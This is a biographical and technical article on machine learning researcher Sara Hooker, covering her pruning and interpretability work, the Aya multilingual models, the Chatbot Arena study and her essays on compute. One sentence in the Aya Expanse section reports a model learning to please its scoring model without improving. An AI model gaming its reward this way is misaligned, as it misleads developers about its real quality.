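# Sara Hooker: Career and Work from Delta Analytics and Google Brain to Cohere For AI and Adaption

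## From Delta Analytics to Google Brain, 2014 to 2022

Sara Hooker is a machine learning researcher and chief executive of Adaption, a San Francisco company she co-founded in 2025 with Sudip Roy, a former colleague at the AI company Cohere. Adaption is trying to build AI models that keep learning after their training ends. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, calls the company a bet against the industry's usual approach of bigger models and more data. Before Adaption, she ran Cohere's nonprofit research lab, Cohere For AI, and before that she spent five years at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group. She became known for her work on compressed and multilingual models and for her essays on computing power, especially "The Hardware Lottery" (2020).

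Nearly all of this work concerns neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "canoe", through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers a network multiplies by are its parameters, or weights, and each one sets how much one unit's output affects another unit. Training starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples, and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Kahn likens this to a blindfolded hiker feeling for the bottom of a valley in baby steps. The number of weights is the usual measure of a model's size. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with the number of weights and the amount of data, which is why big models cost so much to make.

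### Economics, Udemy and Delta Analytics

Hooker majored in economics and international relations, not computer science, at Carleton College in Minnesota. When she graduated in 2013, she planned to end up at the World Bank. Her first job was as an economics analyst at the consultancy Compass Lexecon in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the show notes for her interview on the podcast Datacast. In 2015 she moved to Udemy, which sells online courses, first as a data analyst and then on the engineering team, where she worked on spam detection and course recommendations. A blog profile, *Dr. Sara Hooker*, credits her with the company's first spam detection algorithm. She mostly taught herself, though the same profile mentions a 12-week evening course in AI from the nonprofit fast.ai. She told the conference organiser RE-WORK that her story was perhaps one of "brute force".

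Hooker started the nonprofit Delta Analytics in 2014, though accounts differ slightly on whether she founded or co-founded it. Delta's own description, on Idealist's *Delta Analytics* page, credits a group of Bay Area economic consultants. Hooker was one at the time, so the accounts are easy to reconcile. Delta's volunteers did free data work for organisations that could not afford to hire for it, taught the staff to use the tools, and then handed the work over. Carleton College's *Data for Good* (2021) gives the number of volunteer engineers as 100.

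Delta's best documented project was with Rainforest Connection, a nonprofit that turns recycled mobile phones into hidden listening devices. The phones pick up the sounds of chainsaws and trucks in the forest and alert the authorities to illegal logging, and Delta helped find those sounds in the streamed audio. In Kenya, Delta worked with Eneza Education, which lets students take quizzes by text message. Carleton College also lists an app that matches refugees with volunteer translators and a database on human trafficking. According to The Org's *Sara Hooker* profile, she worked on 29 projects as Delta's volunteer executive director. That count covers only her projects, so Delta may well have completed more.

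She later told RE-WORK that this applied work, more than anything else, showed her that she enjoyed machine learning. Around the same time, she wrote a blog post, "Why 'data for good' lacks precision", which explained the problems with each of four criteria people use to call a project "data for good".

### Google Brain and the lab in Accra

In 2017 Google accepted Hooker into its AI Residency, a programme that brought newcomers into research. According to Fortune, the scientists she began working with that year included Samy Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. Bengio later co-wrote a paper with her. She stayed on as a research scientist until June 2022. She had no doctorate when she joined Google. She took her PhD at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and *Dr. Sara Hooker* places it after her time at Google.

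Some biographies overstate Hooker's role in Google's AI lab in Accra, Ghana, the company's first in Africa, by saying that she established it. Jeff Dean, then a senior fellow at Google AI, and Moustapha Cisse signed the June 2018 announcement, *Google AI in Ghana* (Dean and Cisse, 2018), which gives Cisse's title as the centre's lead. He still headed it when it opened on 10 April 2019, the date given in GhanaWeb's *Google opens Africa’s first AI Research Centre in Accra* (2019).

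But Hooker was there too. Tech Labari's *Google Officially Opens Its AI Research Centre In Accra* places her on a panel that day as one of the members of "the AI Team", which numbered about ten by Cisse's account. A speaker biography from the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning conference, has the heading "Google AI Ghana" above her name. In the RE-WORK interview, she said she had spent much of the previous year in Accra with the researchers building out the lab. She therefore seems to have been a "founding member" of the lab, the phrase used in *Dr. Sara Hooker*, rather than its founder.

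Andrea Frome, Yann Dauphin and Nyalleng Moorosi, who were on a second panel at the Accra opening, all later wrote with Hooker about pruning.

### Testing explanations by deleting pixels

Her first line of research at Google examined whether the standard explanations of what a neural network does are reliable. For an image classifier, an explanation is usually a heatmap that scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the network's answer. Heatmaps are hard to check because nobody knows the true scores. "The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods", an early paper in this line with Pieter-Jan Kindermans as first author, tested whether heatmaps could change because of factors that had no effect on the network's decision.

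In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker and her Google Brain colleagues Dumitru Erhan, Kindermans and Been Kim went on to measure how accurate the heatmaps are. An existing test deleted the pixels with the highest scores and measured how far the network's accuracy dropped. But the network's training data contained nothing like a photograph full of flat grey holes, so its accuracy may drop sharply because the holes are unfamiliar, regardless of what information they removed.

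The team's fix was to retrain, and they called the procedure ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain. It runs as follows:

1. Train a network on a set of images, and use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every image, in the training set and the test set alike.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images. Do this five times, since training involves chance.
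4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the method was at finding pixels that carried information.

A test on a made-up dataset shows why the third step matters. Only 4 of the 16 input features carried any information, and the team removed features using the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless features were gone.

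The real experiment used a standard image network, ResNet-50, and three collections of photographs: ImageNet (over a million images in 1,000 classes), Food 101 and Birdsnap. It covered 18 explanation methods and required 540 altered datasets. Two controls did not use the network. One ranked pixels at random and the other picked out edges.

The network reached 76.68% accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, it scored 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% after retraining on the damaged images. Most of the drop in the older test, which did not retrain the network, therefore came from testing it on images unlike those it was trained on.

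Next to that control the popular methods did badly. The simplest, the gradient heatmap, scores each pixel by how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly:

$$e_i = \frac{\partial A}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the pixel and $A$ is the output in question. Integrated Gradients adds up such gradients in steps between a black image and the real one, and Guided Backprop discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network. On all three datasets, and at every level of deletion, removing the pixels that these methods ranked highest hurt accuracy less than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of 15 noisy copies of the image, was no better. Two close relatives of it beat the random control by a wide margin: SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

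Hooker and colleagues could not explain why those two methods performed best, but they noticed that both tended to delete whole objects, while the others deleted pixels scattered over the picture. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found reason to worry about this pattern in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They processed finished heatmaps without using the network or the data, which cannot add information about the network, yet the ROAR scores often improved, and blurrier maps scored better. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so deleting a solid patch probably destroys more of it than deleting the same number of scattered pixels.

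This critique weakens the ranking of methods, including the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. It may not fully explain why the popular methods failed, because random deletion is about as scattered as deletion can be and still did more damage than they did. The pixels those methods delete may trace the outline of the object, which a retrained network can detect. The gap between 0.5% and 63.53% does not depend on any ranking, and the case against deletion tests without retraining still holds.

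### Where a pruned network loses accuracy

Pruning shrinks a trained network by removing parameters that seem to matter little. Hooker's papers use magnitude pruning, which sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero in stages during training, effectively removing them. "The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks" (2019), which Hooker wrote with Trevor Gale and Erich Elsen, compared pruning methods and found that this simple one performed comparably to more sophisticated ones. Engineers prune networks to fit them onto phones and other small devices, and they can remove most of the weights with very little loss of accuracy on the test set.

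It is also odd that networks have so many weights if most of them do so little. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and her colleagues suspected that average accuracy was too blunt a measure to show what compression loses. An earlier version was titled "Selective Brain Damage", after the human brain, which sheds half its synapses between the ages of two and ten with no obvious ill effect. Her co-authors were Aaron Courville of Mila, Gregory Clark, Dauphin and Frome.

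They trained 30 networks from scratch at each level of pruning, and 30 without any, so that they could tell the effect of pruning from the luck of a single training run. For each class of image they computed how far the network's accuracy on that class lay above or below its overall accuracy:

$$d^{c}_{t,k} = \beta^{c}_{t,k} - \beta^{M}_{t,k}$$

Here $\beta^{c}$ is accuracy on class $c$, $\beta^{M}$ is accuracy on everything, $t$ is the share of weights removed and $k$ is the training run. Subtracting the overall figure matters because otherwise a class could look like a victim merely because everything had got a bit worse. A standard statistical test (Welch's t-test, at the 5% level) then compared the 30 values for pruned networks with the 30 for unpruned ones. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the results were these:

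| Weights removed | Classes with a significant shift | Overall accuracy | Test images whose usual label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 68 | 76.46% | 1,819 |
| 50% | 170 | 75.87% | 2,193 |
| 70% | 372 | 75.02% | 3,073 |
| 90% | 637 | 72.60% | 5,136 |

The top rows should be read with some caution, because a thousand tests at the 5% level will flag about 50 classes by chance, and 68 is not far above that. The 372 and 637 are well above it. Some classes gained relative to the average and others lost, and the average loss was much larger than the average gain. On CIFAR-10, a far easier task with ten classes, removing 90% of the weights shifted only two classes.

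Quantization, the other common way to compress a network, stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 affected between 119 and 144 classes, and the team concluded that quantization was less disruptive than pruning. They compared the 119 with the 637 classes affected by 90% pruning, which favors quantization because 90% pruning compresses the network more. Since 8 bits take up a quarter of the space of 32, the closest comparison is probably 70% pruning, which affected 372 classes and still supports the team's conclusion.

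The last column of the table counts Pruning Identified Exemplars, the team's name for images on which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the 30 unpruned ones. At 90% pruning they made up a tenth of the test set, and even unpruned networks got only 39.81% of them right. The team had 85 volunteers look through 1,230 images, a mix of these and others, without knowing which was which. About 20% of the exemplars had a label that was wrong or that the image could not support, compared with 9% of the other images. About 44% of the exemplars required telling apart near-identical categories, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs, compared with 9% of the others. So a fair share of the images that pruned networks "forget" had no clear correct answer. Pruning's effect on damaged images is harder to dismiss. With one kind of speckled noise added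 to the photographs, accuracy fell from 42.23% for unpruned networks to 25.29% at 90% pruning.

### A worked example: blond hair in celebrity photographs

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi, Clark, Bengio and Emily Denton asked whether the uneven losses affected some groups of people more than others. They trained networks to identify blond people in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and then removed 95% of the networks' weights. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%.

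The paper gives most of its results as relative changes. Converted back into rates, they come out like this:

| | Unpruned | 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.73% | 93.39% |
| Men without blond hair, labelled blond | 0.93% | about 1.4% |
| Women without blond hair, labelled blond | 4.12% | about 4.4% |
| Blond men, labelled not blond | 62.65% | about 67.9% |
| Blond women, labelled not blond | 19.09% | about 26.8% |

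Overall accuracy drops by 1.3 points, which few engineers would worry about. But the rate at which the network wrongly labels men as blond rises by 49.54%, compared with 6.32% for women. For older men, it doubles from 1.12% to about 2.3%. The paper's main point was that anyone looking only at overall accuracy would miss these increases.

Hooker and colleagues also drew the broader conclusion that compression consistently harms underrepresented groups, but their own numbers support this less clearly. The increase for men is large partly because it starts from a very low rate. Blond men are the rarest group in the table, and the errors that concern them, shown in the fourth row, rose by about 5 points, while the same errors for blond women rose by nearly 8. Across all errors, the relative increase is almost identical for men and women, at 24.49% and 24.67%. The example shows that a stable average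 can hide large shifts between groups, but whether the rarest group is harmed most depends on which kind of error one counts.

The paper also proposed using the disagreements to check a model for bias without the labels for sex, age and so on that such checks normally require. Those labels are expensive to collect and raise privacy problems. The method ranks images by how much the compressed and uncompressed networks disagree, and a human expert reviews the highest-ranked ones. In CelebA, rare attributes were overrepresented among those images. The method fails on training images that the networks have learned perfectly, because both sets of networks then give the same answers.

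Tran, Fioretto and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, traced the uneven damage to two differences between groups: the size of their gradients, meaning how strongly a group's examples pull on the weights, and how close those examples lie to the boundary between one answer and another. They also proposed a remedy. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) again used CelebA and the same type of network, pruned as far as 99.5%, with long training runs because these gave higher accuracy and lower bias. That suggests that some of the bias in a pruned network comes from how long it trained.

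All of these were small image classifiers, so their figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is in the compressed language models now in use. Hooker's team listed language and audio among the areas they had not tested.

In the 2019 paper, Hooker and her colleagues criticised a "bigger is better" race in the number of parameters. The images most affected by pruning were often rare, ambiguous or mislabelled, so they suspected that large networks use most of their capacity on such cases, and that cleaning up the data might deal with them more efficiently. Hooker was still working on efficiency when Cohere's founders invited her to lead Cohere For AI, and she left Google in June 2022.

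## Leading Cohere For AI, 2022 to 2025

Cohere For AI grew out of for.ai, a volunteer group that friends, classmates and engineers started in 2017 to bring beginners in AI together with experienced researchers. Two of its founders, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, later started Cohere with Nick Frosst. Cohere is a Toronto company that sells businesses large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Gomez and Frosst invited Hooker, according to Fortune, and the lab launched on 14 June 2022. In the launch statement (Cohere For AI, 2022), she called it "the lab I wish had existed when I entered the field".

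She had joined Google without a doctorate, and she wanted more people to have that chance. In VentureBeat's *Google Brain alum to helm new nonprofit AI research lab*, she said the normal way into AI research was a bachelor's degree, a master's and a PhD, typically in one of a few parts of the world. She said she would consider the lab a success if a brilliant engineer from a place without that access joined one of its programmes.

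### A nonprofit inside a company

Cohere paid for the lab. TechCrunch's *AI startup Cohere launches a nonprofit research lab* (2022) predicted that this would make researchers wary, noting that OpenAI had also begun as a nonprofit. Hooker replied that the lab would have to prove it would not "turn to venture over time", and that a "distinct separation" from Cohere protected its independence.

It is unclear how the lab was separate from Cohere. The launch statement directed job applicants to Cohere's recruitment page, and Hooker's title was vice president, so the staff seem to have been Cohere employees. The lab also used the company's computing power, as Tharin Pillay noted in TIME's 2024 profile of Hooker. Cohere's terms of use forbid training models on the output of its models, and the lab needed a special exception to do so. The lab was "nonprofit" mostly in that it published its papers,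 released its models and charged nothing for its programmes.

The Scholars Program, which the lab announced in September 2022, gives newcomers mentors from the research team and access to the lab's computing infrastructure. The research grants give academics, civic institutions and other organisations with a public purpose free access to Cohere's models. Cohere Labs, as the lab has called itself since April 2025, says its open science community has 4,500 members from 150 countries. The lab worked with over 20 institutions in its first six months, according to a summary of Cohere's *Exploring the Unknown, Together*, and had published dozens of papers by September 2024. Its senior researchers lived in Germany, Denmark, the US, Brazil and Colombia.

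### Writing the Aya dataset

The lab's largest project was Aya, which means "fern" in the Ghanaian language Twi. After its first training, called pre-training, a language model can continue a text but is poor at following requests. Developers fix this by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller dataset), here with pairs of prompts and good replies. Almost all such pairs were in English, and Aya's organisers set out to collect them in other languages from fluent speakers.

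*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year of work with 2,997 contributors in 119 countries. On the project's website, contributors could write a new pair of prompt and reply, edit an existing pair or rate other people's work. The team supplied pairs to edit by machine-translating 100 examples from each of 19 existing datasets into 114 languages and dialects. Other speakers of the language edited the new pairs, and the edited versions then went through another round of rating. A public leaderboard awarded two points for a new pair and up to three for a revision. Halfway through, the team added a quality score based on the ratings, after which people wrote longer replies, though a pair's length correlated only weakly with its approval rating (0.27).

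The finished dataset has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages. Contributors wrote 138,844 of them from scratch, and the rest are edits that changed at least five characters. The team dropped any language with fewer than 50 contributions.

The project deliberately accepted anyone fluent in a language, though TIME and Fortune both call the contributors researchers. In total, 2,997 people registered, and the average contributor was active for five days. As a result, coverage was very uneven, with 14,597 pairs in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote everything, and Zulu and Sindhi each had a single contributor. One prolific contributor misunderstood the format and submitted passages of text cut in two, with the first part as the "prompt". For the smaller languages, the dataset reflects a few people's writing more than how a language community asks and answers questions.

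The team also released the far larger Aya Collection, with 513 million examples in 114 languages. Nearly all of it came from machine translation or from putting existing datasets into templates that fluent speakers wrote.

### Training a model in 101 languages

The first Aya model, Aya 101, came out in February 2024 along with the data. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues built it by fine-tuning mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model (*Aya Model*, 2024). They acknowledged that mT5 dated from 2019 and was weaker than newer models. But its pre-training had covered 101 languages, and adding a language after pre-training is difficult.

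They had 203 million examples but only enough computing time to train on 25 million, so they compared three mixtures. Machine translations made up 70% of the mixture used for the released model, and the volunteers' pairs made up 10%. Because only about 199,500 of the volunteers' pairs were usable, training repeated each one roughly a dozen times. Raising the volunteers' share to 25% left accuracy on the main tests unchanged at 73.9% and made translation into English worse.

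Those main tests covered three kinds of task that the fine-tuning data left out, such as choosing the sentence that best completes a story:

| Model | Languages in fine-tuning | Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 101 | 13 billion | 73.9% |
| mT0 | 46 | 13 billion | 72.9% |
| mT0x | 101 | 13 billion | 65.8% |
| BLOOMZ | 46 | 176 billion | 65.5% |
| Bactrian-X | 52 | 13 billion | 47.3% |

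mT0 and mT0x also started from mT5. The team made mT0x itself, by training on an extended version of mT0's data, so the eight-point gap between it and Aya 101 is good evidence that the new data mixture helped. The lead over mT0 is a single point, though Aya 101 covers twice as many languages. On a translated version of MMLU, a four-choice exam on school and university subjects, Aya 101 averaged 37.3% and mT0 31.5%. Guessing would give 25%, so neither knew much.

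Professional annotators in seven languages preferred Aya 101's written replies to those from mT0 and mT0x 77% of the time. mT0 was easy to beat because its replies averaged only 49 characters, compared with 310 for Aya. The annotators also complained of repetition, false statements and bad grammar, especially in Russian and Serbian, and the team suspected translation errors in the training data. GPT-4 judged Aya 101 against Bactrian-X, which was built on a newer and mostly English model. Bactrian-X won 60% of the comparisons in English, but Aya 101 won an average of 82% in Chinese, Turkish, Telugu and Arabic.

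### Why Aya 23 covered fewer languages

Three months later the lab cut the number of languages to 23. *Aya 23* (Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons: mT5 was out of date, and each extra language leaves less room for the others in a model's shared parameters, a problem called the "curse of multilinguality". The lab switched to Cohere's own Command models, whose pre-training had covered 23 languages, and released versions with 8 billion and 35 billion parameters.

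| Model | Translated MMLU, 14 languages | School maths, 7 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 (13 billion) | 41.1% | 8.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.6% | 27.9% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 47.6% | 34.0% |
| Aya 23 (8 billion) | 48.2% | 36.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 57.1% | 50.2% |
| Aya 23 (35 billion) | 58.2% | 53.7% |

The Aya 23 models improved greatly on Aya 101, particularly in maths. They had a better starting point and covered fewer languages, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. Their lead over other labs' models was small on average but larger in some non-European languages. On MMLU, the larger Aya 23 model beat Mixtral by 12 points in Arabic but trailed it in French, German and Spanish.

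Aya 23 left out people Aya had set out to serve. None of its 23 languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa, and it dropped Malagasy, for which volunteers had written the most. Only 55,000 of the 204,000 volunteer pairs were still of use. Aryabumi and colleagues acknowledged that the selection underrepresented Asia and Africa. Anyone could use Aya 101 commercially, but Maginative's *Aya 23 is a New State-of-the-Art, Multilingual, Open Weights Model from Cohere* reports a non-commercial licence for Aya 23. Both models had open weights, meaning that others could download the parameters, run the model and alter it.

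In September 2024 TIME judged that proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Cohere's own Command R still outperformed Aya. TIME probably meant Aya 101, because the larger Aya 23 was itself a fine-tuned version of Command R. Hooker told the magazine that Aya's value lay in letting others build on it. At least one outside team did so, and *Behind Maya* (2025) describes the resulting model, which handles images and text in eight languages and uses the smaller Aya 23 as its language component.

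### Aya Expanse and Aya Vision

Aya Expanse, released in October 2024, covered the same 23 languages but was trained differently. *Aya Expanse* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team combined three methods from the lab's earlier papers. The team used the first, data arbitrage, because no single model was good enough to write training examples in every language. Several models answered each prompt, a separate model scored the answers, and the team trained on the best one.

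Preference training came next. The team showed the model a better and a worse reply to the same prompt and adjusted its weights to favour the better one. They then repeated this for three rounds with replies that the model had just produced. Further rounds gained little, and sometimes the model learned to please the scoring model without improving. At several points the team also merged models that it had trained on different language families, by averaging their parameters:

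$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the full set of parameters of model $i$ and the shares $w_i$ add up to 1. Merging helped the 32-billion-parameter model up to three times as much as the 8-billion one.

To test the results, the team machine-translated 500 English prompts and had GPT-4o pick the better of two replies. The 32-billion-parameter model beat Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than twice its size, in 54.0% of comparisons. SiliconANGLE (2024) gives its win rates as 76.6% against Mixtral 8x22B and 51.8% against the larger Gemma 2, which is close to a tie. The team had also tried a cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini, but to their credit dropped it because it was biased towards Aya Expanse. Even so, the translated prompts may not resemble what a speaker of Hindi or Vietnamese would ask. Better evidence comes from *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a study of speech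 translation by researchers with no stake in the model. They chose Aya Expanse over Google's newer Gemma 3 27B, partly for variety and partly because it did better in more language pairs.

Aya Vision followed in March 2025 and let users ask questions about a picture in any of the 23 languages. The lab offered its Aya models free on WhatsApp because many people in Africa use the app. It also released a set of test questions about images, with tasks such as reading charts and turning screenshots into code. Outside researchers later translated 135 of these questions into six more languages of Southeast Asia for *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026).

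Much bigger developers have since overtaken Aya 101 in language coverage. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese models, lists Alibaba's Qwen3 with 119 languages and Google's Gemma 3 with over 140, and describes open-weight models as closer than before to the best systems across languages. Aya 101 showed that covering more languages doesn't guarantee quality. The lab has moved back towards broader coverage with Tiny Aya, a family of models that covers more than 70 languages and can run on a phone.

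### The Leaderboard Illusion

The lab's most contested paper began with a complaint about how Chatbot Arena handled Aya Expanse. Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank models, and by 2025 the AI industry and the press treated its ranking as the standard. After submitting Aya Expanse, the lab noticed that the site was showing it to users less often than proprietary models. In November 2024 the lab asked the organisers why, and learned during those talks that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model.

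In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Hooker was a senior author, along with colleagues from the lab and researchers at Princeton, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. They counted 27 versions that Meta had tested privately in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google since January. A company could publish one version's score and withhold the rest.

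This inflates scores even if no version is better than another. Each measured score $\hat{\beta}_k$ is the model's true strength plus some luck in the votes, and picking the highest of $N$ scores also picks the luckiest:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat{\beta}_1, \dots, \hat{\beta}_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat{\beta}_k]$$

To see the effect in practice, the team submitted the same 8-billion-parameter Aya Vision model twice without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

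The study also found that access to data was unequal. A company whose model appears on the site can collect the prompts people type and train on them. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Some of the top companies' models appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the small company Reka. The organisers had also almost stopped showing 205 models, though they officially listed only 47 as retired. To estimate how much the data helped, the team fine-tuned a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

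LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024. It said it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in 2025, including vision models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also said that ArenaHard uses an AI judge rather than human voters, and that open models received 40.9% of the site's votes, not 8.8%. The disagreement over vote share is mostly about definitions. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the study's own total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

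A more serious disagreement is over how much private testing raises a model's score. Using simulations, Singh and colleagues estimated a boost of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena replied that these estimates depended on how much the simulated versions were assumed to differ. It calculated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would fade as new votes came in. It also noted, correctly, that the scores of the two identical Aya models were within each other's margin of error, but a company that can choose between two such scores will still publish the higher one. The study gives good evidence that the bias exists, but only weak evidence that it is large.

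Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the operators' first replies, on Twitter, did not address cherry-picking. In their longer response, they promised to label a score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, if the provider had tested more than 10 versions at once. They also promised to mark retired models and to state explicitly that every provider may test several versions. They did not take up the study's main recommendation, to publish every score. The authors disclosed that they had models on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

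### Collaborators and departure

Shayne Longpre of MIT, a co-author of the Arena study, also worked with Hooker on the Data Provenance Initiative, which traces where AI training datasets come from and what their licences allow. This information is often badly documented. In October 2023 Longpre and Hooker announced the initiative's search tool, the Data Provenance Explorer, on Cohere's blog. The Aya team used the initiative's licence records to choose datasets it could legally include, and cited its finding that 73% of popular instruction datasets were mainly in English.

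Hooker's closest collaborators at the lab were Ahmet Üstün and Marzieh Fadaee, who share senior or leading credit with her on most of the Aya papers. Julia Kreutzer, Beyza Ermis, Shivalika Singh, Viraat Aryabumi and John Dang were also frequent co-authors. Phil Blunsom, then Cohere's chief scientist, co-wrote several of the model papers. Sudip Roy, who later founded Adaption with Hooker, co-wrote *Aya Expanse*.

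In August 2025 Hooker announced that she would leave in September. Days later Cohere appointed Joelle Pineau, formerly head of Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, as its first chief AI officer, according to BetaKit's *Cohere president Martin Kon stepping down, remains “key member” of the team*. Pineau's new job included overseeing Hooker's lab. Hooker stayed through September to handle applications to the Scholars Program, and Cohere promoted Fadaee to succeed her. BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* includes no explanation from Hooker or the company for her departure.

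## Her essays on computing power and AI policy

Hooker has written three long essays on computing power. In 2020 she argued that hardware helps determine which research ideas succeed. In 2024 she argued that lawmakers were wrong to use the compute behind a model as a sign of how dangerous it is, and in 2025 that making models bigger was improving them less and less. All three essays are based on the idea that how much a unit of compute can achieve depends on the algorithms and hardware used with it.

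### The Hardware Lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Hooker uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the parts by 1989, including backpropagation, which calculates how much to adjust each weight, but most of the field adopted deep (many-layered) networks only after 2010.

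She blames much of the delay on the standard processor, the CPU. It can follow complicated instructions, but it works through them roughly one at a time and fetches its data from memory through a single channel. A neural network mostly needs an enormous number of simple, independent multiplications. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers designed for video games and animation, can do many of these at once, and in the 2000s a few researchers began to train networks on them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to classify cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

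Hooker expected such lotteries to get worse. A new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so chipmakers designed for ideas that were already commercially successful. She pointed to capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, which ran reasonably well on CPUs but terribly on GPUs. Pruning, her own speciality, had the same problem because it leaves zeros scattered through a network, and chips in 2020 mostly could not take advantage of them.

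The cat example is good evidence that the wrong hardware can hold back a good idea. Showing that today's chips are holding back a better one is much harder, and Hooker admits that nobody can easily tell whether a failed idea would have worked on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, might have failed anyway. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers have more control than the word "lottery" implies, because they can write algorithms for chips that are still in development and so help create a market for them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the effect double-edged, because concentrating on what current machines do well also speeds up progress.

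In Carnegie Council's *Responsible AI & the Ethical Trade-offs of Large Models, with Sara Hooker* (2024), Hooker said the race between AI developers had made the hardware lottery worse by pushing hardware towards one type of workload. She wants governments to fund research into other kinds of hardware, which she considers too risky for private companies.

### What a compute threshold counts

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy places extra duties on a model's developer. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker examined the thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

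Developers can estimate the figure before training starts. The usual formula, which appears in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the work per parameter per token: one multiplication and one addition to produce the output, then about twice as much to work out the adjustment. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

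$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

which is just under the EU threshold. With 24 trillion tokens the same model would cross it.

The formula leaves out everything that happens after training. Producing an answer takes about $2N$ operations per token, so this model would use around 7 × 10^13 FLOP for a 500-token reply. If it first wrote 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it would use about a hundred times as much and would probably do better on hard problems, but its training compute would still be 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

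Such omissions can be large. Hooker cites an estimate, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also uses, that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The 70-billion-parameter model would then perform like one trained with between 3 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The low end of that range is above the EU threshold, and the high end is also above the American one.

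### Hooker's case against thresholds

Hooker first argues that the relationship between compute and performance changes quickly. Cleaner data lets developers train models with less compute. Fine-tuning, access to search tools and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) improve a model with little extra training compute. A new architecture can change the relationship altogether, as the transformer did for language. She accepts that bigger models produce more toxic text and are more likely to leak private data they have memorised, but both problems appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

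She then argues that FLOP is a badly specified measure. Neither policy explained how to count a model that uses only some of its parameters for each input, or a product that combines several models. When one developer releases a model and another continues training it, nobody may know the total compute used. The executive order also set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At least one model had already exceeded that sixfold but did not seem more dangerous than its predecessors. Developers could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data. A single threshold also penalises multilingual models such as Aya, which tend to need more compute for each added language.

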